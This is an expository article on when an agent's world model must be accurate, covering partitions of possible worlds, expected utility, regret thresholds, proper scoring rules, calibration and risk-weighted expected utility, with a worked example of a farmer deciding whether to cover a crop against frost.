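# When an agent's world model needs to be accurate: decision-relevant distinctions and modular world models

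## What a world model is, and how a choice depends on it

A world model is whatever in an agent lets it predict the results of its actions. A farmer's sense of which evenings end in frost is one example, and a robot's routine for estimating where it will be after turning its wheels is another. All world models omit some things and get others wrong, often without harm. A driver can plan a route on a map that lacks half the side streets, but the plan may fail if the map lacks a river. So which faults in its model does an agent need to correct?

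The question of when an agent's world model needs to be accurate belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent (anything that makes choices, such as a person, firm or machine) should act given what it believes and wants. It also belongs to agent foundations, a newer field that studies mathematically what agents are and how they can pursue goals inside a world larger than themselves. Economists face the same problem. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) repeats an old warning from statistics that, since all models are wrong, one should watch for what is "importantly wrong". Explaining what makes an error important requires a few definitions.

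### Worlds and acts

Much of the vocabulary comes from Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), which often uses eggs as an example. Suppose a cook has a dozen eggs and cares only about which are rotten. Each egg is either rotten or good, so there are 2¹², or 4,096, ways the dozen could be. Each of these is a *world*, one complete way things could be as far as the problem is concerned. A real egg also has a weight and a history, but a world leaves these out because they don't matter to the cook's problem.

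Savage called the complete description a "state of the world". Writers on planning use "state" for the situation at one moment in a problem that unfolds over time (three eggs in the bowl, then four). It is less confusing to use "world" for the complete description and "state" for the situation at one moment.

An *act* is something the agent can choose to do. In Savage's best-known example, five good eggs are in a bowl, and a sixth, of unknown quality, lies beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Breaking it into the bowl yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, but no omelette and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. Using the saucer yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a five-egg omelette if it is rotten, with a saucer to wash either way. Savage identified an act with its list of results, which is formally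 a function that assigns one outcome to each world.

The cook may also be unsure what an act would do, such as whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette. Savage handled this by listing a separate world for each possibility. The egg is either good or rotten, and one rotten egg either would or would not spoil the omelette, so there are four worlds. In each world, every act has one definite outcome. Facts about how actions work are therefore part of the world, and an agent can be uncertain about them just as it can about other facts.

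### Partitions

A cook who wants only the one brown egg in the dozen can consider two possibilities instead of 4,096 worlds: the brown egg is rotten, or it is good. Each possibility groups together 2,048 of the original worlds, which differ only in the condition of the other eleven eggs. A division like this, which puts every world in exactly one group, is called a *partition*, and its groups are called cells.

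*Refinement* means splitting a partition's cells into smaller ones. If the cook starts to care about a particular white egg as well as the brown one, the two cells become four, with 1,024 worlds in each. *Coarsening* means merging cells, as happens if the cook stops caring about the white egg. Some partitions are neither refinements nor coarsenings of each other. Sorting the worlds by how many eggs are rotten gives thirteen cells, from none to twelve, but it does not refine the brown-egg partition, because when exactly one egg is rotten, it may or may not be the brown one.

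Savage called a simplified description of this sort a small world, and the full description it stands in for is now called the grand world. He thought small worlds were unavoidable because an agent who tried to consider every possible plan against every possible world could not even plan a picnic. He also admitted that he had no criteria for choosing a small world. He suspected that the choice depended on judgment and experience, and that nobody could state complete and sharp general principles for it. Much later work has tried to find such principles.

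### Utility, probability and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty with the example of someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. It assigns two kinds of numbers to the example.

*Utility* measures how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. Staying dry without carrying an umbrella has a utility of 10, staying dry while carrying one has a utility of 5, and getting wet has a utility of 0. *Probability* measures how likely each world, or each cell of worlds, is. Decision theorists usually interpret it as the agent's degree of confidence, but it can also mean objective chance or the confidence that the evidence warrants. In this example, the probability of rain is 0.6.

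The *expected utility* of an act is the average of its utilities across the worlds, with each weighted by its probability:

EU(act) = sum over all worlds *w* of P(*w*) × U(outcome of the act in *w*)

Taking the umbrella gives a utility of 5 in any weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. The rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so the walker should take the umbrella.

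The choice depends on how far apart the utilities are as well as how they rank. If the utilities become 8 for being dry and free, 4 for carrying the umbrella and 2 for getting wet, their order is the same as before. But taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it behind scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice, because getting wet is no longer so much worse than carrying an umbrella. Adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which choice is better.

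*Regret* is how much worse the agent does than the best it could have done, in expected utility or in chance of success. With the original numbers, a walker who leaves the umbrella at home has a regret of 5 − 4 = 1. Unlike everyday regret, this doesn't depend on hindsight, so it is still 1 if the sun comes out. If an agent's own probabilities are inaccurate, we have to calculate its regret with better ones. Otherwise, an agent could eliminate its regret just by changing its beliefs.

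When an agent either reaches its goal or misses it, the natural measure is its chance of success. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use this measure to define a failure rate δ in *General agents contain world models*. The agent must reach its goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible agent's probability of success. If the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time, a failure rate of 0.1 means succeeding at least 72% of the time.

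### What counts as a world model

To choose by expected utility, an agent has to predict what each act could lead to and how likely each outcome is. The agent's world model is whatever supplies these predictions. It may be an explicit table, a set of equations, or habitual expectations that the agent can't put into words.

Richens and colleagues define a world model precisely for problems that unfold over time. In the true environment, each action taken in each state has some probability of leading to each possible next state. A world model is any approximation of those probabilities that is accurate to within a stated error. The definition needs this allowance for error. *World model*, an agent-foundations reference page, rejects defining a model as something with exactly the same structure as the thing it represents, because an agent typically could not hold a perfect copy of the world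 in its mind.

How much error an agent's world model can tolerate depends on what the agent uses it for. *Agents Modeling the World*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example of a robot that calculates its position only from its own movements. Wheels slip, and no wheel has exactly the right diameter, so small errors add up until the estimate is useless. Yet a route on a map can help the same robot a great deal, even though the map leaves out most of what the robot will have to do along the way. The textbook concludes that there is usually no best model of the world independent of what the agent will do with it.

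AI researchers now use the term much more loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, finds it applied to learned simulators, video generators and systems that predict observations and actions jointly. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that no definition is universally accepted and that the term now also covers programs that generate photorealistic video without any representation of action. Such a program is not a world model in the sense that matters for choice if it can't distinguish what happens when the agent turns left from what happens when it turns right. Richens and colleagues note that the term is also used for a system's internal representation of the current state of the world, without any prediction. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), another survey, comes closest to the decision theorist's view, because it measures the value of a world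 model by the quality of the decisions that the model makes possible.

### The farmer and the frost

A simple decision illustrates these definitions. A farmer must decide whether to cover a crop tonight, when there may be frost. Covering it costs 10 whether or not frost comes. If the crop is uncovered and frost comes, the farmer loses 50. In this example, the covers work perfectly and nothing else is at stake.

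| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the crop | −10 | −10 |
| Leave it uncovered | −50 | 0 |

The two columns are the cells of a partition, which divides all the ways the night could go by whether there is frost. The entries are utilities. Treating sums of money as utilities assumes that a loss of 50 is exactly five times as bad as a loss of 10, which would be false for a farmer whom a loss of 50 would bankrupt. The same method works for that farmer with different numbers in the table.

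Say the farmer puts the probability of frost at 0.4. Covering the crop has an expected utility of −10. Leaving it uncovered has an expected utility of 0.4 × (−50) + 0.6 × 0 = −20. The farmer should cover. If the probability were 0.1 instead, leaving the crop uncovered would come to −5, and the covers should stay in the barn. (Somewhere between those two figures the better choice switches.)

Covering a field does not change the weather, and deciding to cover it is not evidence about the weather. Decision theorists disagree about how to calculate expected utility when an act is evidence about which world the agent is in, but their formulas give the same result here.

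Meteorologists call this set-up the cost-loss model. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on machine-learned weather forecasting, traces it to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977. In *The Value of Frost Forecasting*, Baquet, Halter and Conklin (1976) simulated the choices of orchard operators deciding whether to protect their trees from frost. They estimated that the US Weather Service's frost forecasts were worth $5.39 per acre per day, averaged over the season.

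### Two ways a model can fall short

The farmer may divide up the possible worlds sensibly but assign them *wrong probabilities*. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.4 probability of frost, but after a run of mild nights the farmer believes it is 0.1 and leaves the crop uncovered. At a probability of 0.4, leaving the crop uncovered has an expected utility of −20, while covering it has −10, so the regret is 10. Better records or a better forecast would correct the error without changing the farmer's list of possibilities.

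Consulting several sources doesn't guarantee that any of them is right. A farmer's two forecasts can both be wrong, though the farmer may assume that one must be correct. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* observes that formal treatments often make a similar assumption, following the statistician Abraham Wald, that the correct model is among those under consideration. The paper studies decision makers who fear that none of their models is correct.

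The other fault is *missing distinctions*. Suppose a farmer knows exactly what share of the season's nights bring frost but ignores the sky, even though frost is more common after clear evenings than after overcast ones. The farmer's probability is right on average but the same every night, so the farmer either always covers or never covers. On a clear evening this fault looks just like a wrong probability, since the seasonal figure is too low. But no other single figure would fix it, because one that suits clear evenings is too high for overcast ones. The farmer has to refine the partition so that it separates clear evenings from overcast ones.

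A missing distinction can also concern how bad an outcome is. The table has one column for frost, which treats every frost as equally damaging. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) also treats frost protection as a yes-or-no choice, but it lets the loss depend on the temperature. In its model, the plants die at or below a certain temperature and are safe from three degrees above it, and the loss falls linearly in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a shopper choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend. The shopper enjoys lemonade more on a hot day than on a cold one, so "I drink lemonade" has no settled value, and a list of outcomes that leaves out the weather is too coarse for the decision.

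Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem under changing awareness*, distinguishes two forms of the problem. A planner choosing an island site for a nuclear power plant may treat a tsunami as a single possibility, without considering which direction it would come from, or may not think of tsunamis at all. Overlooking hail would be the farmer's version of the second, more serious omission. The table already includes nights with hail, since a partition covers every world, and most of those nights presumably fall in the "no frost" column. But a farmer who has never considered hail has entered a loss of 0 there, and only someone who has thought of hail can see the error.

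A world model can leave out many distinctions without making the agent's choices worse. Dietrich mentions a person who ignores the result of a coin toss when deciding what to cook, because it doesn't affect the meal. The farmer can ignore the coin too, but whether the farmer can also ignore the clouds depends on how much they change the probability of frost, and on the 10 and the 50 in the table.

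## Which differences between possible worlds can change the best action

The farmer can ignore a coin toss because each action has the same payoff whether the coin lands heads or tails. The economist Jacob Marschak turned this idea into a general rule in *The Payoff-Relevant Description of States and Acts* (1963) and restated it in *Economics of Information Systems* (1969).

To apply the rule, we draw up a table with a row for each available action, a column for each world, and the payoff (the utility) of each action in each world. We merge identical columns. We also merge identical rows, since it makes no difference which of those actions the agent takes. We then remove any *dominated* action, meaning one whose payoff is never higher than that of some other action and is lower in at least one world. The remaining table is a payoff-relevant description of the problem.

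Crossing out an action can make more columns identical. Suppose the farmer also owns some torn covers, which cost 10 to put out and blow off in a wind. Calm frosts and windy frosts then need separate columns, because the torn covers work only in calm ones. But the good covers also cost 10 and never do worse, so the farmer can cross out the torn ones and stop distinguishing calm frosts from windy ones.

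Two things can be equivalent for one purpose and not for another. In Marschak's example, carrying a gallon of whiskey 100 miles costs the same as carrying a gallon of gasoline, so a haulier can treat them alike when working out costs, but the customer can't when working out benefits.

A fact can also matter as evidence without being payoff-relevant. Frost does the same damage under a clear sky as under cloud, so Marschak's rule merges "clear with frost" and "overcast with frost". The farmer should still look at the sky to estimate the probability of frost, but given that estimate, the clouds make no difference to the choice.

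### Two looser tests

Marschak's rule separates some worlds that the agent could safely merge. Suppose that on some frosty nights a water pump also freezes, which costs the farmer 7 whatever happens to the crop. On those nights, covering the crop has a payoff of −17 and leaving it uncovered has a payoff of −57, instead of the usual −10 and −50. The rule separates these nights from other frosty nights because their payoff columns differ, but covering is better by 40 in both cases.

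A second test therefore merges two worlds when the *differences* in payoff between the actions are the same. This is safe because only the differences affect which of two actions, *a* and *b*, has the higher expected utility:

EU(*a*) − EU(*b*) = sum over all worlds *w* of P(*w*) × [U(*a*, *w*) − U(*b*, *w*)]

If the difference in payoff between two actions is the same in two worlds, then only the worlds' combined probability matters when choosing between those actions. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) also relies on the fact that only payoff differences within a world affect the choice. In one example, a woman loses 1 if it rains and she has an umbrella, and 4 if she doesn't have one. She loses at least 1 in the rain whatever she does, so Levinstein subtracts 1 from both losses before comparing her options, leaving the difference of 3 unchanged.

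The merged description is enough to decide about the covers, but not to predict the night's total losses or decide whether to replace the pump. The test has to use utilities rather than money, because for a farmer close to bankruptcy, losing 7 on the pump could make losing the crop much worse, and the differences would no longer match.

A third test merges worlds whenever the same action is best in both. This works if the agent will know which cell it is in before it chooses, but it can fail when the agent is uncertain. Suppose *a* beats *b* by 1 in one world and by 100 in another, while *b* beats *a* by 10 in a third.

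| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Expected advantage of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of *a* over *b* | 1 | 100 | −10 | |
| Probabilities, first case | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Probabilities, second case | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | −3.51 |

The third test merges Worlds 1 and 2, since *a* is best in both. The merged cell has a probability of 0.5 in either case, so an agent that knows only this can't tell the cases apart. But *a* is the better choice in the first case and *b* in the second. With World 3 at 0.5, the choice switches when the probability of World 2 is about 0.045. (Recording an average advantage for the merged cell would solve the problem, but only while Worlds 1 and 2 keep the same relative probabilities.)

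The farmer would have the same difficulty if some frosts were light and did only 12 of damage. Covering would be the right action in both light and hard frosts, but in a light frost it would be only 2 better than leaving the crop uncovered. If nearly all frosts were light, the farmer should leave the crop uncovered even with a 0.4 probability of frost.

### How a new option can make a distinction matter

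All three tests depend on which actions are available. With only the good covers, the farmer has no reason to distinguish calm frosts from windy ones. Suppose the farmer buys a fan, which costs 4 to run and protects the crop completely in a calm frost but not at all in a windy one. Running the fan has a payoff of −54 in a windy frost and −4 otherwise.

At a 0.4 probability of frost, covering still has an expected utility of −10. If frosts come only on calm nights, the fan is better, at −4. If half of them come on windy nights, the probability of a windy frost is 0.2, and the fan has an expected utility of −4 − 0.2 × 50 = −14, which is worse than covering. The fan is better only if the probability of a windy frost is below 0.12, so a farmer who ignores wind may now choose badly, even though the wind itself hasn't changed.

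A new action can also make a distinction unnecessary by dominating an old action, which the agent can then ignore. A free cover that always worked would dominate everything else the farmer could do about the crop, so the farmer would use it every night and could stop distinguishing frosty nights from mild ones.

Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, gives a "canonical" description of a world as a list of what every action would lead to. The set of possible worlds therefore depends on which actions are available. If two actions can each either save the crop or lose it, there are four possible worlds, and adding a third such action makes eight.

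This approach creates a difficulty for theories such as Savage's, which infer an agent's beliefs from its preferences among acts. Those theories include imaginary acts that assign any outcome to any world. Schipper describes some of these acts as incoherent because they give an action a result that contradicts the world's list. Schipper considers three ways of dealing with them and finds that each limits what choice experiments can reveal about beliefs.

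### When a wrong probability changes the choice

An agent that has merged its worlds correctly can still give the cells the wrong probabilities. Whether this matters depends on the probability at which the best action changes. In the original frost problem, with only two actions, covering the crop always has a utility of −10, and leaving it uncovered has an expected utility of −50*p*, where *p* is the probability of frost. The two are equal when *p* is 0.2, so the farmer should cover the crop when *p* is above that *threshold* and leave it uncovered when *p* is below it.

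Suppose the farmer believes the probability is 0.6 when it is really 0.9. This large error causes no regret, since the farmer should cover the crop either way. Now suppose the farmer believes it is 0.15 when it is really 0.25. The error is only a third as large, but the farmer leaves the crop uncovered, for an expected utility of −12.5 instead of −10, a regret of 2.5.

The same calculation works for any choice between acting and not acting when one event matters. Say that acting is better by *G* if the event happens and worse by *C* if it doesn't. For the farmer *G* is 40, the 50 of damage prevented minus the 10 for covering, and *C* is 10. If *p* is the true probability of the event, the expected advantage of acting is:

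*pG* − (1 − *p*)*C* = (*G* + *C*) × (*p* − *C*/(*G* + *C*))

The threshold *t* is therefore *C*/(*G* + *C*), which is 10/50 or 0.2 for the farmer. The sum *G* + *C* is the *stake*, here 50. An agent that believes the probability is *b* makes the wrong choice only if *t* lies between *b* and *p*, and its regret is then:

regret = stake × |*p* − *t*|

Otherwise its regret is zero. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) proves this result for a stake of 1. In the example above, the regret is 50 × (0.25 − 0.2) = 2.5.

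The regret depends on how far the truth is from the threshold, not on how far the belief is from it. If the true probability is 0.25, a farmer who believes 0.01 has the same regret as one who believes 0.15, because both leave the crop uncovered. A small error can cause large regret only if the stake is large. When the threshold lies between the belief and the truth, the truth is at least as close to the threshold as to the belief, so the regret can't exceed the stake times the size of the error.

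New options can move the thresholds. Suppose the farmer can also use a thin sheet, which costs 4 and reduces the damage from frost from 50 to 20. The sheet is the best choice when the probability of frost is between about 0.13 and 0.3. Believing 0.15 when the truth is 0.25 is now harmless, because the sheet is best at both probabilities. But believing 0.25 when the truth is 0.35, which was harmless before, now leads the farmer to use the sheet instead of the good covers, with a regret of 1.

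### Accuracy as average performance over many decisions

An agent often forms a belief before it knows which decisions the belief will affect. One frost forecast may serve many growers, who have different thresholds for acting because their crops and costs differ. How much harm does an error do on average across all these decisions?

Suppose every decision has a stake of 1, and the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the belief is wrong by *d*, the threshold falls between belief and truth in a fraction *d* of the decisions. In those decisions the distance from threshold to truth ranges evenly from 0 to *d*, so the average regret is *d*/2. In all the others it is zero. The average over every decision is therefore:

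expected regret = *d* × *d*/2 = (*b* − *p*)²/2

The average loss is half the squared error in the probability. Believing the probability is 0.6 when it is 0.9 causes an average loss of 0.045, nine times the 0.005 from believing it is 0.15 when it is 0.25. For the farmer, however, only the smaller error caused any loss.

We can observe whether frost came on a given night, but not how probable it was. Forecasters therefore use the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability *b* and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For an event with true probability *p*, the expected Brier score is (*b* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term is the same for every forecast, so half the difference between two forecasters' expected scores equals the difference in their average regret. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification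 Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states the link between Brier scores and regret without the factor of one half, which doesn't affect which forecast ranks higher.

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, built on 1966 work by Shuford and colleagues to develop a much more general result about *proper scoring rules*, which are penalties that give a forecaster no reason to misstate their belief. The Brier score is one example. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not proper, because someone who thinks rain has a probability of 0.6 does best under it by announcing 1.

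Schervish's theorem links proper scoring rules to choices between two actions. Apart from some technical exceptions, every such rule is a weighted average of losses across decisions with different thresholds. The weight on each threshold reflects how often the agent expects to face such decisions and how much is at stake in them. Levinstein works out the weights for three well-known rules:

- The Brier score weights all thresholds equally.
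- The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1.
- The spherical score puts more weight on thresholds near 0.5.

The right measure of accuracy depends on the decisions an agent will face. Levinstein cares a great deal whether the chance of his house burning down this year is 0.01 or 0.0001, because that affects how much he should pay for insurance. The difference between one in a million and one in ten million has almost no practical effect, though it changes the logarithmic score. For rain, he expects most of his decisions to depend on whether the probability is above or below roughly 0.5, so the spherical score suits him better.

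Some philosophers would object to this approach because they think that accuracy is valuable in itself and that a measure of it shouldn't depend on anyone's practical plans. Without claiming to refute them, Levinstein argues that they have trouble explaining why only proper scoring rules are acceptable and which one to use, whereas someone who starts from practical decisions can answer both questions.

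If one forecast leads to lower losses than another at every threshold, it is better for every user. *Murphy diagrams* show whether this is true by plotting each forecast's average loss against the threshold. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that a forecast whose curve is lower everywhere scores better on every proper scoring rule. If the curves cross, two proper scoring rules can rank the forecasts in opposite orders, according to *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023).

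Flores and colleagues found a case like this in medicine. Guidelines often recommend the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer is above a threshold, but they disagree about whether that threshold should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. The team compared four statistical models of breast cancer risk, including one they had trained with a 2% threshold in mind. That model had the worst Brier score, at 0.0415, against 0.0263 for each of the others. But when they averaged regret only over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, it had the lowest regret, at 0.000545 against 0.000662. A hospital that chose by Brier score would have rejected the best model for this decision.

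The same paper suggests that researchers rarely think about thresholds when they evaluate such models. It surveyed 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, using a language model to identify the measures in each. At two of the conferences, more than half of the relevant papers reported accuracy, the share of cases that a model classifies correctly, which treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

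### Judging forecasts by the decisions they lead to

A user who can't see the true probabilities can still compare forecasts with outcomes. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as forecast, so that it rains on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast of rain. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two benefits for anyone who acts on calibrated forecasts. Their average losses will match what they expected from the forecasts, and they couldn't have done better by using the same forecasts differently.

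The usual measure of miscalibration, *expected calibration error*, is the average gap between forecast probabilities and actual frequencies. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, show that it can be a poor guide to how much miscalibration harms decisions. In their example, half the forecasts give a 40% chance of rain when it actually rains 20% of the time, and half give 60% when it rains 80% of the time. The calibration error is 20 percentage points. But someone who carries an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50% makes the same choices they would make if they knew the actual frequencies, because each forecast is on the same side of 50% as the frequency.

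Other people could lose by trusting these forecasts. Someone with a threshold of 0.3 and a stake of 1 would wrongly take an umbrella on the days with a 0.4 forecast, and their regret would average 0.05 over all days. Hu and Wu therefore define *calibration decision loss* as the most anyone could lose by trusting the forecasts in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that this loss is at least the square of the expected calibration error and at most twice that error.

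Decision loss is also easier to reduce than calibration error. Hu and Wu consider a forecaster who makes *T* predictions in a row, while an adversary who knows the forecaster's method picks the outcomes. Their algorithm reduces the expected decision loss roughly in proportion to 1/√*T*, apart from a logarithmic factor. No method can reduce the expected calibration error that fast. Forecasts can therefore become safe to act on before they are well calibrated by the usual measure.

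Measuring decision loss from a limited record is harder. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the forecasts are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No two forecasts are the same, so the record contains only one outcome for each. The measured loss is the apparent gain from changing each forecast, with hindsight, to match its outcome of 0 or 1. It is at least 1/9 however long the record is, although the true loss is zero.

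Gopalan and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting which corrections count, for instance to those that keep the forecasts in the same order. Bairaktari and colleagues object that these corrections can miss some faults, such as general overconfidence, and prefer to change how people use the forecasts. If users round each forecast before acting on it, many forecasts share the same rounded value, and the record shows how often the event followed each value. Their new measure, based on a softer version of this grouping, limits what any user can lose and needs close to the smallest possible amount of data. Halving the error with the best earlier measure of this kind took about eight times as much data.

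*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) studies forecasts of more than two possible outcomes and considers only decisions with a fixed number of actions. It shows that a manageable number of examples is enough to check whether forecasts are reliable for all such decisions, and to correct them if they aren't. The paper also points out that a forecaster who always gives the overall average passes this check perfectly. Suppose frost has a probability of 0.5 on clear evenings and 0.1 on overcast ones, and the two are equally common. A farmer who believes the probability is 0.3 every night is perfectly calibrated, and covers the crop every night. On each overcast evening, covering the crop costs 10, while leaving it uncovered would cost 5 on average.

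## When possible worlds can be grouped without changing the choice

Marschak's payoff-relevant description merges worlds only if each act has the same payoff in all of them. Most groupings people use are looser. A farmer's "frost" covers light frosts and hard ones, and "the crop survives" covers years when it sells well and years when it doesn't. An agent can still choose well with such groupings if it gives each one the right average utility and keeps that average up to date.

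### Savage's worry about small worlds

Savage gives the example of Jones, who can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep it. The simplest analysis treats these as three certain outcomes. But the convertible is fragile, and worth having only if Jones gets the long holiday somewhere warm that he hopes for. An illness in the family would make him wish he had kept the money, while high inflation would make him glad he had spent it. Owning the convertible is therefore an outcome in the small world (the simplified description) but a gamble in the grand world (the full description).

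When can an agent treat such gambles as certain outcomes? Savage's method of inferring beliefs from preferences requires the preferences to obey seven axioms. He found that preferences in a small world can obey all seven and still yield probabilities that disagree with the grand world's. He called such a small world a pseudo-microcosm, and used "microcosm" for a small world whose probabilities and utilities both agree with the grand world's.

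For example, suppose a farmer thinks frost has a probability of 0.1, and a neighbour tries to infer this probability from the farmer's choices between bets that pay a bale of hay. Frost kills the pasture, so a bale has a utility of 3 for the farmer if frost comes and 1 if it doesn't. A bet that pays a bale if frost comes has an expected utility of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. A bet that pays a bale if a spinner stops in a marked quarter of its dial has an expected utility of 0.25 × (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1), which is also 0.3. The farmer is indifferent between the two bets, so the neighbour wrongly concludes that the farmer thinks frost has a probability of 0.25.

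Savage worked out the size of this distortion:

inferred P(cell) = P(cell) × (average value of the prize in that cell) / (average value of the prize overall)

Here the inferred probability of frost is 0.1 × 3/1.2 = 0.25. This figure still ranks bets on hay correctly, because Savage's small-world utilities compensate for the error, but it can lead to a wrong choice in another decision. Covering the crop is worthwhile only if the probability of frost is above 0.2, so a neighbour who uses the inferred figure to decide for the farmer would wrongly cover it, with a regret of 5.

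The distortion disappears if the prize is worth the same, on average, in every cell. Savage thought that a lottery drawn from a drum would meet this condition, since the numbers drawn don't normally affect what a car is worth to the winner. He thought the danger of being misled was remote. But he could find no way to check the condition without relying heavily on the grand world, and he saw that as a reason for caution.

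### Giving each cell its average utility

Savage's formula gives each outcome one utility, whichever world it occurs in. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, points out that this is sure to work only if the outcomes are so detailed that they settle everything the agent cares about. Joyce prefers a formula from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which assigns utilities to combinations of an act and a cell:

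EU(act) = sum over all cells *E* of P(*E* given the act) × U(act and *E*)

The last term, U(act and *E*), is the average utility of the worlds in the cell if the agent performs the act, with each world weighted by its probability within the cell. This makes the formula *partition invariant*, meaning it gives the same answer however finely we divide the worlds.

Suppose a light frost has probability 0.3 and causes 12 units of damage to an uncovered crop, while a hard frost has probability 0.1 and causes 50. If there is a frost, it has a 0.25 probability of being hard, so the average damage from a frost is 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 50 = 21.5.

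| Cells | Expected utility of leaving the crop uncovered |
|---|---|
| Light frost, hard frost, no frost | 0.3 × (−12) + 0.1 × (−50) + 0.6 × 0 = −8.6 |
| Frost, no frost | 0.4 × (−21.5) + 0.6 × 0 = −8.6 |
| One cell for everything | −8.6 |

Covering the crop still costs 10, so the farmer should leave it uncovered, and all three descriptions lead to that choice. A farmer who uses the hard-frost figure of −50 for every frost instead calculates a value of −20 for leaving the crop uncovered, and wrongly covers it.

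The agent has to work out the average separately for each act, because an act can change what a cell is likely to contain. A driver who divides journeys into those with a crash and those without should give "crash" a higher utility with a seat belt on than with it off. In evidential decision theory, the agent calculates the average using its probabilities given the news that it will perform the act, while in causal decision theory it uses its probabilities about what the act would bring about. Joyce shows that both theories can be written as versions of Jeffrey's formula, although the usual versions of causal decision theory are not partition invariant. In *Interventionist decision theory*, Stern (2017) responds to Joyce with a variant of David Lewis's causal decision theory that is meant to handle small-world decisions.

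Joyce thinks every reasonable theory of choice must be partition invariant, because people only face small-world decisions. But partition invariance doesn't supply the averages. The farmer could learn the 21.5 figure by averaging the losses from past frosts, without recording how hard each one was. That figure will be right as long as hard frosts remain a quarter of the total.

### A rule that gives different answers at different levels of detail

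Some people dislike risk in ways that expected utility theory does not allow. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak developed *risk-weighted expected utility* to accommodate them. To calculate it, we start with the utility of the worst outcome. For each step up to a better outcome, we add the increase in utility multiplied by *r*(*p*), where *p* is the probability of doing at least that well and *r* is a function that reflects the agent's attitude to risk. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, the total is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent gives each increase a weight less than *p*, and Buchak's usual example is *r*(*p*) = *p*².

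Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, show that this rule is not partition invariant. They consider a gamble with three equally likely outcomes, whose utilities are 0, 1 and 2. The probability of getting at least 1 is 2/3 and the probability of getting 2 is 1/3, so with *r*(*p*) = *p*² the gamble scores:

0 + (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9

Now merge the two lower outcomes. On its own, an even chance of 0 or 1 has a risk-weighted value of (1/2)² × 1 = 1/4, so the merged outcome gets a utility of 1/4 and a probability of 2/3. The step from there up to 2 is 7/4, and the gamble scores:

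1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9

The grouping can therefore change the choice. An agent choosing between this gamble and a certain utility of 1/2 would take the gamble under the first description and refuse it under the second. The gamble's ordinary expected utility is 1 under both descriptions.

The difference is a result of the theory's purpose, which is to respond to how widely the outcomes are spread, and merging outcomes changes the spread. Buchak accepts this and says that the theory applies only to final outcomes, meaning those whose value doesn't depend on anything further about the world. Thoma and Weisberg argue that this requirement undermines the main example in the theory's favour, which comes from the economist Maurice Allais. People choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

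| Gamble | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 90% | 0 | 10% |
| D | 89% | 11% | 0 |

Most people prefer A to B, and many of them also prefer C to D. Expected utility theory rules out this combination because moving from A to B makes the same trade as moving from D to C. Both moves give up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million and an extra 1% chance of nothing. The risk-weighted rule allows both preferences. For example, if nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and *r*(*p*) = *p*², then A scores 1 and B scores 0.9901, while C scores 0.02 and D scores 0.0121.

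These calculations treat "$1 million" as a final outcome, but a winner might still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. Thoma and Weisberg replace each prize with a bell curve of ways that life could turn out, centred on utilities of 0, 1 and 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2. B now beats A, 0.900 to 0.887, and C still beats D, −0.073 to −0.079. Expected utility theory gives the same preferences with these utilities. Once we count everything else that could happen, A is no longer a safe option, so a rule that rewards safety gives it less of an advantage.

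Thoma and Weisberg also tried functions of the form *r*(*p*) = *p*ˣ, with *x* from 1 to 10. None of them recovered the usual preferences at a standard deviation of 0.2. At 0.1, values of *x* from 2.05 to almost 2.9 do, but then bad luck equivalent to losing a million dollars would be a ten-standard-deviation event, which they find implausible. They also think *x* = 2 is already extremely cautious. Someone with that value, and with utility proportional to money, would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299.

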